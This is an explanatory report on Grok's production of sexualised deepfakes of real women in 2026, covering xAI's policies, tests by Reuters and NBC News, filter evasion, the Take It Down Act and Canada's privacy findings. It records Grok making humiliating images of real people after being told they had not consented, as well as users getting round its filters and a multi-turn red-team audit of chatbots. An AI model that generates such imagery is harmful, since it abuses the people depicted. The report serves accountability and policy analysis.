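xAI permits much more sexual material than OpenAI or Google does. Besides offering Spicy mode, it has let Musk set the standard in public posts. Musk wrote that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", in line with R-rated films, the American category that under-17s may watch only with an adult. On 12 March 2026 Musk put it more briefly: "If it’s allowed in an R-rated movie, it’s allowed in Grok Imagine", as quoted in Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*.

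The film standard is a poor guide to deepfakes because it leaves out consent. An actor in a nude scene has agreed to appear in it, so the rating depends only on what is on the screen. A partly clothed woman held captive could easily appear in an R-rated film. The June videos are objectionable because the women in them were real and had not agreed. The word "imaginary" in Musk's first statement excluded real people, but the March sentence has no equivalent.

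Grok also exceeded Musk's standard in the fully explicit videos of apparently invented women that WIRED reported on. They showed more than upper-body nudity, and more than most R-rated films would. Either xAI does not enforce the standard or its filters cannot block videos that violate it, even when no real person is involved.

The written rules are stricter about real people, and xAI has tightened them. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* banned pornographic likenesses and included a general ban on violating a person's privacy. It apparently had no separate rule on undressing people, because xAI cited the ban on pornographic likenesses when it described its policies to the Canadian regulator, and would surely have mentioned a nudification clause too if one had existed. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August under the company's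 new name. It forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". The second phrase covers the captivity scenes much more clearly than the ban on pornography did.

The October version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) warns that if users choose certain features or enter suggestive language, Grok may respond with "some dialogue" involving coarse language, sexual situations or violence. Press reports often cite another phrase, "sexual situations", from this passage as proof that xAI's terms allow explicit images, but the warning is about conversation and appears in a section that also sets the minimum age at 13. It shows that the company expects sexual output, but it doesn't authorise any particular image or override the ban on sexualising real people.

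### Adult content and the protection of real people

Allowing adult content seems to make real people harder to protect. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider (2025), three months before the January scandal began, that a company that draws no hard line will face "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, agreed that a model that allows nudity is "much more nuanced" to control than one with hard rules (Tangermann, *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*). McNulty was talking about children, but the same reasoning applies to adults.

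A tool that bans all sexual images only has to detect whether an image is sexual. A tool that allows some must also work out whether the person shown is an adult and whether she is real. Whether she is real is very hard to judge from a picture, because a private woman's face looks no different from an invented one.

A tool that allows some sexual images also risks refusing legitimate requests. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests for sexual images in a day, 2,000 of them for images of real people. (These numbers are invented.) Its check for real people catches 90 per cent of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other requests. It would stop 1,800 deepfakes and miss 200, but also refuse 4,900 requests that the rules allow. Nearly three quarters of the refusals would be errors, many of them affecting paying customers, and the company would be tempted to loosen the check. A company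 that bans sexual images altogether could refuse all 100,000 requests without denying customers anything it had promised them.

In a May disclosure to potential investors, SpaceX said that Grok's more irreverent modes carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", International Business Times UK reported. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, so this is a weak admission, but it makes it hard for SpaceX to argue that the modes and the imagery are unrelated.

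The difficulty doesn't excuse every failure. A company could allow nude pictures of invented adults and still refuse any sexual edit of an uploaded photograph. This would protect most private women, because a generator generally needs a source picture to reproduce the face of someone who isn't famous. It would also block some harmless edits of synthetic pictures, which seems a minor drawback. Celebrities need further protection because a generator may already have learned their faces, but their names and faces are also the easiest to put on a blocklist, so the famous women in WIRED's material should have been among the easier people to protect.

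Some critics think that xAI chose weak protection for commercial reasons. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to the company describing some of Grok's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" and gave Spicy mode as an example, according to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The Independent reported a Washington Post investigation in which insiders alleged that xAI had cut safeguards against sexual material to make Grok more popular, and had ignored employees' warnings. These allegations are unproven. If they are true, the adult content and the poor protection of real people had a common cause, and Grok's record would be weaker evidence of how well a careful company could allow adult content while protecting real people.

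### The argument that no filter can be complete

Social Media Today argued in its report on the June findings that xAI may never be able to prevent this kind of misuse entirely, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and blocking particular commands leaves other routes to the same picture. The article added that xAI still did not seem to have taken every available measure.

The first part is almost certainly true, because OpenAI's checks let some forbidden images through in its own tests and a determined user can keep trying. In the September test, 0.52 per cent of hostile sexual requests succeeded. At that rate, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden image. That is a good reason to suspend people who keep trying, as well as to improve the filters.

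But some filters are much leakier than others. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot in May and June, the same period as WIRED's investigation. The researchers used long conversations to try to draw out several kinds of harmful content covered by Canada's online safety law. About one attack in three succeeded overall. On the same attack, one product answered roughly two times in three and another refused almost every time, a fortyfold gap. The researchers concluded that each maker chooses its level of protection.

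The audit did not include Grok and covered much more than images, so it can't rank Grok against the others. It does weaken the idea that the technology determines the result. It also shows that comparisons can quickly go out of date, because a single Gemini update made some harms easier to produce and others harder, while leaving the overall failure rate roughly unchanged.

Pfefferkorn offered a more specific defence of AI companies in a January PBS interview, in a segment by Landers, Cuevas and Craig. Pfefferkorn said that effective safeguards are difficult to build and that users are creative in getting round them. American law also makes the work harder. It has no exemption for research on illegal imagery, so developers risk prosecution if they deliberately try to make their own model produce such images to find and close gaps in its safeguards. Pfefferkorn wants a legal safe harbour for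 good-faith testing.

This is a real handicap, especially for preventing child abuse material. But OpenAI and Meta are subject to the same American law, so the handicap can't explain why their tools refused the kind of requests that Grok had fulfilled.

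## What xAI and X said and removed

WIRED asked xAI and X about the material on Grok.com, and neither company answered. International Business Times UK reported that the images and videos disappeared from the site shortly afterwards, and that X took down the matching links for breaking its rules. The exact interval isn't public, but the clean-up probably took days at most, because Clubic reported that the items were still accessible in the week of its 12 June article.

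xAI, X and Musk seem to have made no later statement on the June findings. X published a long statement in November, but it responded to lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

xAI hasn't explained why the pages on Grok.com became unavailable. Users may have withdrawn a few, but dozens disappeared soon after a press inquiry, so xAI more likely took them down. We don't know whether it deleted the files or only disabled the share links, whether it banned the users, or whether it looked for similar items that WIRED hadn't found.

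### The April statement

The closest thing to an official position is a statement X's safety team made in April, after NBC News reported similar material. The team said X's rules forbid "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and any use of its tools to "undress real people", according to International Business Times UK.

This is a weaker commitment than the one in January, when X described technical steps to stop the tool from making certain images, because a company can truthfully say it prohibits something its tool still does. But xAI still maintained elsewhere that new safeguards blocked explicit deepfakes made without consent.

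The April prohibition clearly covered the nude and sexual deepfakes of real women that WIRED found. Its wording applies less clearly to the captivity videos, because a partly clothed woman may not count as "explicit", and a user who asks for a new scene hasn't obviously "undressed" anyone.

### Making, hosting and removing

A company that runs both an image generator and a website can have separate duties not to make sexualised deepfakes, not to host them, and to remove them when they are reported. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI asked it both to disable Grok's ability to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and to eliminate what already existed, according to *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*, a summary by the law firm McCarter & English. They also wanted action against offending users and a way for people to decide whether Grok may alter their content.

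The June findings relate most directly to the hosting of deepfakes, because the pages were on xAI's own site. An item is evidence of what Grok could still generate only if a user created it after the block of 14 January, and Grok.com does not show creation dates. The companies did fairly well on removal, since the reported material was removed.

The removal shows that xAI could act quickly once it had the addresses. It also suggests the company did not want to defend the pages, although companies under press scrutiny sometimes remove material their rules allow.

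It is much weaker evidence about routine monitoring. Monitoring had evidently missed these items up to that point, but we can't tell how many others it had caught. For example, 50 sexualised deepfakes would be left for reporters to find if users had shared 1,000 and xAI's own checks had removed 95 per cent of them, or if users had shared only 50 and xAI had checked nothing. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, so a slow but working system might still have caught them, but slowness would not excuse missing anything that had been up for months.

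A better test would be to find a set of such links, report none of them and see how many are still up a month later. But that would leave the women exposed for that month, so journalists have good reason not to run it. xAI could settle the matter more easily by publishing how many items it removes before anyone complains.

In May, X said it had invested in automation and outside partners to deal proactively with known NCII, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* (2026). A new video made by Grok is not yet on any list of known images, so finding it takes a classifier or a person.

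### The Take It Down Act

The American law most relevant to the June events is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The first of its two main parts makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made images, defined in the Act as "digital forgeries". If the person is an adult, the publisher must have intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. This part took effect immediately.

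The second part is the removal rule, which took effect on 19 May 2026, a little over three weeks before the reports on WIRED's findings. It works like this:

1. The person shown, or somebody she has authorised, sends the platform a written request. She must sign it, give enough information to locate the image, state briefly that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and include contact details.
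2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
3. If the platform fails to do so, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action. Penalties run to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

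A woman doesn't need an account on the platform to make a removal request, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. But McCarter & English note that the FTC Act, through which the agency enforces the rule, gives victims no express right to sue. If a platform ignores her request, she can complain to the FTC, but she then has to rely on the agency to act.

A journalist's email starts the 48-hour deadline only if the journalist is acting for the woman in the picture. None of the coverage mentions a request from any of the women, several of whom may not have known that the pages existed. xAI therefore probably had no obligation under the removal rule to take anything down in June. The rule does not require a platform to search for unreported deepfakes, and it does not restrict what an image generator may produce.

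Some of the law's supporters expected more from it. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor, wrote in January that X must change or the Act "will soon require them to", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Here's When Elon Musk Will Finally Have to Reckon*. By June the removal rule was in force and the pages were still up, though X could have been complying fully with the rule.

The duty to remove copies is also narrow. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the "reasonable efforts" requirement among the points that remain uncertain. Even on a generous reading, the requirement covers only identical copies. A user whose video is removed can ask Grok for a slightly different one, and the woman depicted would presumably have to find the new video and send another request.

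### Whether the Act reached the June material

X is almost certainly a covered platform. The FTC's chairman wrote to X and fourteen other companies in May about the deadline (FTC, 2026). xAI was not on the list, and it is less clear whether the Act covers Grok.com. The Act covers websites that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, as well as those that publish or host NCII in the regular course of business. Grok.com is primarily a chatbot and image tool, and its share links are a side feature.

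The FTC seems inclined to read the definition of a covered platform broadly. In May it sent warning letters to twelve companies with "nudify" tools for apparently failing to offer a removal process (FTC, 2026). In its template for these letters, the FTC says staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform. Those services exist to undress people, while Grok does many other things. The agency would have a reasonable argument that Grok.com is covered too, but it could lose.

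It is also arguable whether a share link "publishes" anything, because the Act doesn't define the word. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis by lawyers who advise Congress, suggests that a court might not treat an image sent to one other person as published, although at least one federal court has taken a broader view under a different provision. On the Service's reasoning, the law might not cover a link sent to a single friend but should cover one posted on X, as some of WIRED's were.

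The removal rule might not cover AI-made images. The criminal part of the Act mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service describes two readings. A court could infer that Congress left forgeries out on purpose, or it could conclude that the rule covers them because the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate depiction. The second reading seems better, and the FTC has adopted it in its guidance.

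Visual style matters more here than it did for the January pledge. An image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. The crime therefore excludes the animated items, and probably the giant's fist as well, however realistic the woman looks. The removal rule has no realism test of its own, so it might cover items that the crime does not, but no court seems to have decided this.

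The clothed scenes are harder to bring under the Act, which takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. That law requires nudity, sexual fluids or "sexually explicit conduct". The scene of Ashley St. Clair dancing in a bikini contains none of these. A captivity scene might just qualify, because the criminal statute that defines such conduct, published by GovInfo, includes simulated "sadistic or masochistic abuse". A lawyer could argue that a giant gripping a half-dressed woman is such abuse. But the statute also requires the simulation to be graphic or lascivious, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The Act therefore probably did not cover most of the clothed captivity videos, even though they broke the broader undertaking that xAI described to the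 Canadian regulator.

The crime does not apply if what the image depicts is "a matter of public concern", and a defendant might argue that this exception covers images of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez because she is a member of Congress. That argument should fail for an invented nude, because the public learns nothing about her work from it. The removal rule has no such exception, so a removal request from her would be simpler than a prosecution.

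### Enforcement so far

The FTC does not appear to have announced any action against X or xAI under the Act. Apart from the May letter, which only reminded X of the deadline, the agency's public work has focused on nudification services and consumers. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which covers platforms that miss the deadline. Agencies often investigate without saying so, and the FTC may have complaints about Grok pending.

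On 7 January, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate X, arguing that X might have violated the Act by failing to remove images (NCOSE, 2026). That part of the complaint was premature, because the removal rule would not take effect for another four months. In March, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called enforcement a top priority but said he hoped the agency would "never have to enforce it". CyberScoop, which reported the remark, thought xAI would probably be one of the agency's early opponents.

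In January, neither X nor xAI had a formal takedown system, according to Gizmodo. Indicator's comparison of platforms, *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, found that by May X's app let users report content specifically under the Act. It is unclear whether Grok.com had an equivalent option in June.

If the FTC brought a case, xAI might invoke Section 230, which protects websites from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether that protection still applies under the removal rule. The defence would also be harder for xAI than for a social network hosting users' uploads, because the protection depends partly on who created the material. Grok generated these pictures, so xAI would have to argue that it had no part in creating them.

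The penalties may not be much of a deterrent. If xAI ignored valid requests to remove 40 items, and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $2.1 million.

### Imran Ahmed's criticism and the companies' best answer

In response to the June findings, Imran Ahmed of CCDH accused Musk of "knowingly" adding "a perverse feature" to X that made it easy to undress women and children, and of ignoring the "predictable damage". He added that explicit content was apparently "still being hosted on Grok and shared on X".

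The second claim is well supported, since WIRED found the pages and they came down after it asked. The first is partly right. The damage was predictable, because consumer groups had asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine in August 2025, four months before the "Edit Image" button appeared. But the button edits any picture, and adding it does not prove that Musk intended it for undressing people. His public enthusiasm for bikini pictures in January makes it easier to believe that he was indifferent to the harm than that he planned it.

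International Business Times UK reported Ahmed's remarks alongside CCDH's January estimate, which it described as three million "explicit" images. That overstates the estimate, which included images of people in swimwear. Many of those images would fall outside both the April prohibition and the Take It Down Act.

The companies did not answer Ahmed, but what they have said and done elsewhere suggests their best reply. They could first point to the users, since the rules forbid this material and Musk warned in January that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer consequences". Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after reports from X, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating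 nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). The companies could add that filters have improved, that they removed what WIRED showed them, and that they have promised further proactive checks.

The improvement is the best part of this reply, because outside researchers and frustrated users noticed it too. Ahmed's criticism leaves this out.

Blaming users is a less convincing defence. A user chose each scene, but xAI's system generated the image and its website served it to anyone with the link. It is fair to hold users responsible for what they ask for, and suing or banning them may deter others. But their responsibility doesn't explain why xAI, which had promised to search for such images, left these online for a magazine to find.

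## Earlier tests by Reuters and NBC News

Two news organisations had checked the January pledge before WIRED did. In early February 2026 the news agency Reuters published a test in which its reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures. In April the American broadcaster NBC News reviewed what users had been posting on X. Both found Grok still making images that xAI had said it would block. NBC News also found far fewer of them than in January, which could have several explanations besides better safeguards.

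### Reuters: asking Grok directly

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the agency's report. They did this in two rounds:

| | First round | Second round |
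| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Requests that produced sexualised images | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

The reporters gave Grok made-up stories with the photographs, saying that the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit, and sometimes that he or she was shy or had survived abuse. Grok complied in 45 cases in the first round. In 31 of them, a reporter had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17, including some of the same cases, a reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. In one exchange, Grok kept making sexualised pictures of a man after a reporter told it that the man had seen the earlier ones and was crying.

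It isn't clear whether the warnings made Grok more careful, because Reuters did not report how many of the ten failed requests in that round also included a warning that the person was vulnerable. If all ten did, Grok complied with 31 of the 41 requests with a warning, or 76 per cent, and with every request without one. If none did, it complied with all 31 requests with a warning.

These warnings matter because an image tool normally can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, and many people edit holiday pictures of themselves. Here the user had made the lack of consent clear. A filter that checked the whole request should have caught that, but one that checked only for particular words about clothing or nudity might have missed it.

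The second round is the fairer test of the pledge, because some requests in the first may have arrived before the block was working properly. xAI says the block reached all three routes on 14 January, the day the first round began. By 27 January the block was almost two weeks old, and Reuters had first asked the companies for comment five days earlier, but Grok still complied with two in three requests. *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), a summary of the test by the security company Malwarebytes, puts the two rounds five days apart, but the gap was eleven days.

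The drop from 82 to 67 per cent could mean that xAI had improved its filters between the rounds, or it could be chance. With so few requests, a difference that large would appear at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Neither X nor xAI would say whether they had made any changes.

Grok failed to produce the images 24 times across both rounds, apparently only seven times with a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases it did not answer, gave a generic error or produced pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. Substituting an invented person is arguably a decent safeguard, since it avoids depicting the real one. But Reuters could not always establish why a request had failed, so the 24 failures cannot all be counted as safeguards working.

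The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. Social Media Today later wrongly cited the test as showing that users could still get "deepfake nudes" from Grok. The pictures were closer to the bikini images of early January. They would mostly fall outside the Take It Down Act, but within the undertaking on sexualised deepfakes that xAI described to the Canadian privacy regulator.

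### Men, women and the other chatbots

Most of the reporters were men, and Grok's safeguards may have been weaker for men than for women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that a reporter at The Verge found around the same time that Grok rarely refused to undress him in photographs he had uploaded, though it sometimes blurred the result.

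Reuters' totals don't separate men from women, so they can't show how often Grok complied when the subject was a woman. If the requests were spread evenly over the nine reporters, about 29 of the 43 in the second round would have concerned men, and Grok fulfilled 29. The match is probably a coincidence, and Reuters describes at least one picture of a woman in a bikini. The pledge covered identifiable people of either sex, so Grok broke it regardless.

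Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. None of them produced any images, and their refusals usually included a warning about consent. This comparison is fairer to Grok than WIRED's in June because Reuters also counted the requests that Grok refused.

The Reuters test may make Grok's rivals look a little better than they are, though. Someone who really wants to humiliate a colleague has no reason to tell a chatbot, so the Reuters requests should have been unusually easy to refuse. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama might have done worse on requests that didn't mention consent. Grok's result looks worse for the same reason, because it failed on requests where the abuse was most obvious.

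xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies", which it sent repeatedly. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was watching how people used its tools closely. Meta said its AI tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply.

At least one check from the same weeks had a more favourable result. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported for Euronews that Grok did not fulfil a request for a sexual image on 20 January and responded that xAI had blocked such pictures of real people. But a single refusal is weak evidence, because a tool that complies two times in three will still turn down a given request a third of the time. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is also not good evidence that they work.

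### NBC News: a month of posts on X

NBC News reviewed public posts on X from the previous month instead of prompting Grok itself, and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Users had put women into more revealing clothes, from sportswear to fancy-dress costumes. In a statement on the findings, NCOSE (2026) noted that many of the women were pop stars or actors.

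The choice of clothes suggests that X was better at blocking particular garments than at blocking sexualisation. In late January, Conger and colleagues noticed that the @Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in other close-fitting outfits. Some of the April pictures did not clearly break X's statement of 14 January, but the broader undertaking that xAI described in Canada would cover any that were sexual when taken as a whole.

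Famous women seem to have been more prominent among the targets in April than in January, when most of the targets on X were ordinary users. Perhaps undressing strangers in replies to their posts had declined more than making celebrity deepfakes. It is equally possible that reporters found celebrities easier to recognise, as WIRED's reporters presumably did in June.

The outlets that summarised the review do not explain how NBC News searched for the posts or how many it looked through. Any such search misses many posts. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, reported collecting 1,641 requests to @Grok in one hour on 7 January. That is about a quarter of the number of sexualised images that Genevieve Oh had counted per hour a day earlier. CIR had to search by keyword and within X's limits on data collection, and it warned that its data were a snapshot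 with a built-in selection bias. The dozens of images that NBC News found are also a minimum.

### What a test and a review each measure

A controlled test like Reuters' measures how the tool responds to requests. The reporters knew every request they had made, so they could calculate how often Grok complied. But that rate applies only to their own requests. It would have been the same however many real users were making similar requests, and nobody knows how many were.

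A review of posts shows the images that users made of real women and chose to publish, so it can establish that the harm was continuing outside a test. It can't give a failure rate, because requests that Grok refused produce no image, and it misses images that users kept private.

Neither method measures the total number of sexualised deepfakes. The number that appear in public equals the number users request, multiplied by the share of requests Grok fulfils and the share of results that become public. Reuters estimated the share fulfilled, but only for the kind of request it made. NBC News saw some of the deepfakes that had become public.

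The number of public images can fall much faster than the share of requests that Grok fulfils. In an invented example, users make 100,000 requests in a month, Grok fulfils 80 per cent of them and all the results are public, which gives 80,000 public images. In a later month, users make 20,000 requests, Grok fulfils 67 per cent and only a tenth of the results are public. That leaves 1,340 public images, a fall of 98 per cent, even though Grok still fulfils most requests. Reuters' high rate in January is therefore compatible with the much smaller number of images that NBC News saw in the spring.

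To measure the volume, someone would have to repeat the count that Conger and colleagues made in January, and nobody seems to have done so for April or June. The nearest thing to an overall figure is X Corp.'s claim to the Canadian privacy regulator that violations had fallen by half.

### Why fewer images appeared on X

The number of sexualised deepfakes on X almost certainly fell. Reuters observed by early February that the @Grok account was no longer producing as many. In April, 9to5Mac, MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) and heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* all mentioned the decline, but they were summarising NBC News, so they count as one observation. International Business Times UK reported that the researchers WIRED quoted in June also saw fewer such images and partly credited the new filters.

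Social Media Today thought instead that xAI had mainly restricted access to the image tool by charging for it, and had not really improved the safeguards. Conger and colleagues wrote that the charge significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted. CIR pointed out that payment also makes it easier to trace users and harder for them to return after a ban, which might deter people who would have used an anonymous account to undress someone.

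But the charge is unlikely to explain everything, because the mix of images changed as well as the number. In AI Forensics' samples, the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 per cent. A charge that deterred all kinds of users equally would not have changed that share.

The charge alone could explain the fall in the share only if paying users had already wanted very different images from everyone else. Before the change, paying users made 22 of every 100 images, and about 50 of every 100 showed minimal attire. For fewer than 10 per cent of paying users' images to show minimal attire, they could have made only about two of those 50, and non-paying users would have made the other 48. Non-paying users would then have been at least six times as likely as paying ones to ask for such images. That is hard to believe, though some paying users may have become more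 cautious once the scandal was in the news. A filter on @Grok probably caused much of the fall. Complaints on Reddit and deepfake forums support this, because users there objected to stricter moderation and not to the price.

Even a crude filter could have stopped a large share of the images. CIR found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, much of it apparently copied and pasted. Blocking those phrases would stop many casual users, though persistent ones could easily get around it. On 9 January, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two ways users were getting round the restrictions. This would explain why the images on X became much rarer while Reuters' reporters, who wrote their own requests, still got what they asked for most of the time.

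Apple's conduct is further evidence that the software changed. In a letter to three US senators dated 30 January, Apple said both the X and Grok apps had broken its App Store rules, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected xAI's first fix as inadequate. It then judged that X had "substantially resolved" its violations but Grok had not, and threatened to remove the Grok app. It approved a later version of Grok as "substantially improved".

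Apple gave its approval no later than 30 January, and on 27 and 28 January Grok was still fulfilling two thirds of Reuters' requests. Unless xAI made a big change between 28 and 30 January, Apple approved Grok as "substantially improved" while its failure rate was still high. Apple was also answering senators who had accused it of tolerating the apps, so it had some interest in describing the result favourably.

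The craze may also have faded on its own, because people quickly tire of jokes and fads on social media. Interest would probably have fallen by April whatever xAI did, but fading interest is a poor explanation for the abrupt change in mid-January.

Finally, some users may have moved from public threads to private generation because @Grok now charged for images and posted them publicly. The Verge's reporter could alter photographs for free on the Grok app, in the chatbot on X and on Grok.com, which did not require an account. Desmarais reported that AI Forensics had found people using the website to get round the restrictions on X. In its April reply to NBC News, X listed "continuous monitoring of public usage" among its safeguards, which on its face does not cover what people make in private.

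How many users moved is unknown. AI Forensics and WIRED had reported explicit material on Grok.com on 7 January, before the restrictions began, so its presence there doesn't by itself show that users moved. Showing a shift would require counts of private deepfakes from before and after mid-January, which even xAI says it can't reliably provide. If the number of private deepfakes rose, some of the improvement on X came only from users making them privately instead.

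## The Canadian privacy regulator's findings

xAI's admission that it can't reliably count private deepfakes came out of a Canadian investigation that got more information from the two companies than any journalist had. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the results on 11 June 2026 as PIPEDA Findings #2026-004, a day before International Business Times UK reported what WIRED had found on Grok.com. PIPEDA is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal law on how Canadian businesses handle personal information. The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that xAI and X Corp. had both broken it and had not yet resolved the problem.

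Dufresne was already investigating X Corp. when the scandal began. On 15 January, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced that he was widening that investigation to cover Grok and starting a related one into xAI. The Office relied on written answers from the companies and on public sources, and it doesn't mention any tests of Grok by its own staff. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves, which makes their admissions fairly reliable but is a reason to be careful with figures that favour them.

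### The two questions

PIPEDA protects information about identifiable people, which in the Office's view includes a deepfake of a real person. When Grok takes in a photograph, alters it and posts the result, it collects, uses and discloses personal information, and the law imposes duties at each step. The law also binds foreign companies that have a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users there, and xAI about 1.3 million. The law protects a Canadian woman even if she has never used either service.

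The Office limited itself to sexualised deepfakes and asked two questions:

1. Did the companies have valid consent from the people shown?
2. Would a reasonable person think it appropriate to handle personal information for an image service that can produce sexualised deepfakes?

### Consent

Businesses can sometimes rely on implied consent, but under the Office's guidelines they generally need express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The Office found that all three conditions applied. The information was sensitive because sexualised deepfakes concern a person's body and sex life. A woman doesn't expect a stranger to turn her holiday picture into a sexualised deepfake, and she may not have posted the picture herself. The possible harm to her was serious enough to meet the third condition.

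The companies said that none of Grok's three routes had a process for getting consent from the people in the pictures.

The Office wanted companies to verify the consent of the person depicted, so a declaration by the user, like the one OpenAI requires for uploads to Sora, probably wouldn't have been enough.

### Are users or companies responsible?

The companies argued that it wasn't their job to obtain consent because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". According to X Corp., a user who instructs @Grok to make a picture initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI argued that the person who types the request is the one who collects, uses or discloses the information. Both also argued that PIPEDA did not require them to get consent because users act for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

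This argument has some merit, since nobody would blame the maker of a word processor for a libellous letter, but it would leave a large gap in the law. PIPEDA exempts individuals who handle information for purely personal reasons, so a man who made deepfakes for his own amusement would have no duties under it, and neither would the company whose system made them.

The Office based its reply on what the companies do. According to its privacy policy, xAI collects users' requests, the images they upload and Grok's output. X Corp.'s policy covers posts and interactions with them. The companies built the image tool, host it and offer it as part of a business that earns money from subscriptions and, at X, advertising. They are therefore accountable for what it produces, regardless of who typed the request.

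Two Canadian law firms read the decision as a warning to the whole industry. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concluded that AI companies can't avoid accountability by presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries. Torkin Manes' *A Grok and a Hard Place* also describes platforms as accountable for misuse they could have foreseen.

The Office's reasoning is most convincing for @Grok, because xAI runs the account that publishes the pictures. On Grok.com, the user decides whether to create a share link, so the companies have a better case that the user is the one disclosing the image. But that would not excuse xAI for generating the image or keeping the page online. The comparison with a word processor also fails here, because Grok generates the content itself.

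Dufresne did not excuse users. He said at a news conference that criminal law "can and should deal with some of those issues", but that relying on it means reacting after significant harm has happened, as Bryant reported in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. A company can prevent an image from being made in the first place.

The companies still reject the Office's conclusions, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

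### Would a reasonable person find it appropriate?

Samra points out that PIPEDA's second test applies even when a company has consent. The Office used four factors from the Federal Court case *Turner v. Telus Communications*: how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a legitimate need for it, whether a less invasive method would achieve the same ends at comparable cost, and whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy.

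The companies did best on the second factor. The Office accepted that both had a genuine business interest in offering an image tool, and the companies said they had never intended it to make sexualised deepfakes. But the Office considered that this interest didn't extend to a tool that lets users make such deepfakes without consent.

On the third factor, the Office found that the companies could have offered much the same tool with strong safeguards from the start, at comparable cost. It gave no cost figures, but the claim is plausible because ChatGPT and Gemini also edit photographs, and both refused the requests that Reuters sent them in January.

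The Office conceded that it may be impractical for a social network or a free chatbot to check the consent of everyone in a picture. It didn't accept this as an excuse, because the companies' own decisions about what to build and release had created the difficulty. If they couldn't verify consent, they had to prevent sexualised deepfakes effectively. They hadn't, so the harm clearly outweighed the benefits and the answer to the second question was also no.

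Dufresne said the number of deepfakes must fall to "almost zero, if not zero". A standard of zero would rule out practically every tool that can draw people, since even OpenAI's filters are imperfect. "Almost zero" is more sensible, but the Office did not put a number on it, so the companies can't know exactly what would satisfy the Office.

### The risk assessments

The Office also examined the companies' privacy impact assessments, in which a business works out how a product might harm people's privacy and what to do about it. According to Samra, PIPEDA doesn't expressly require these assessments. They matter here mainly as evidence of what the companies had considered before the scandal.

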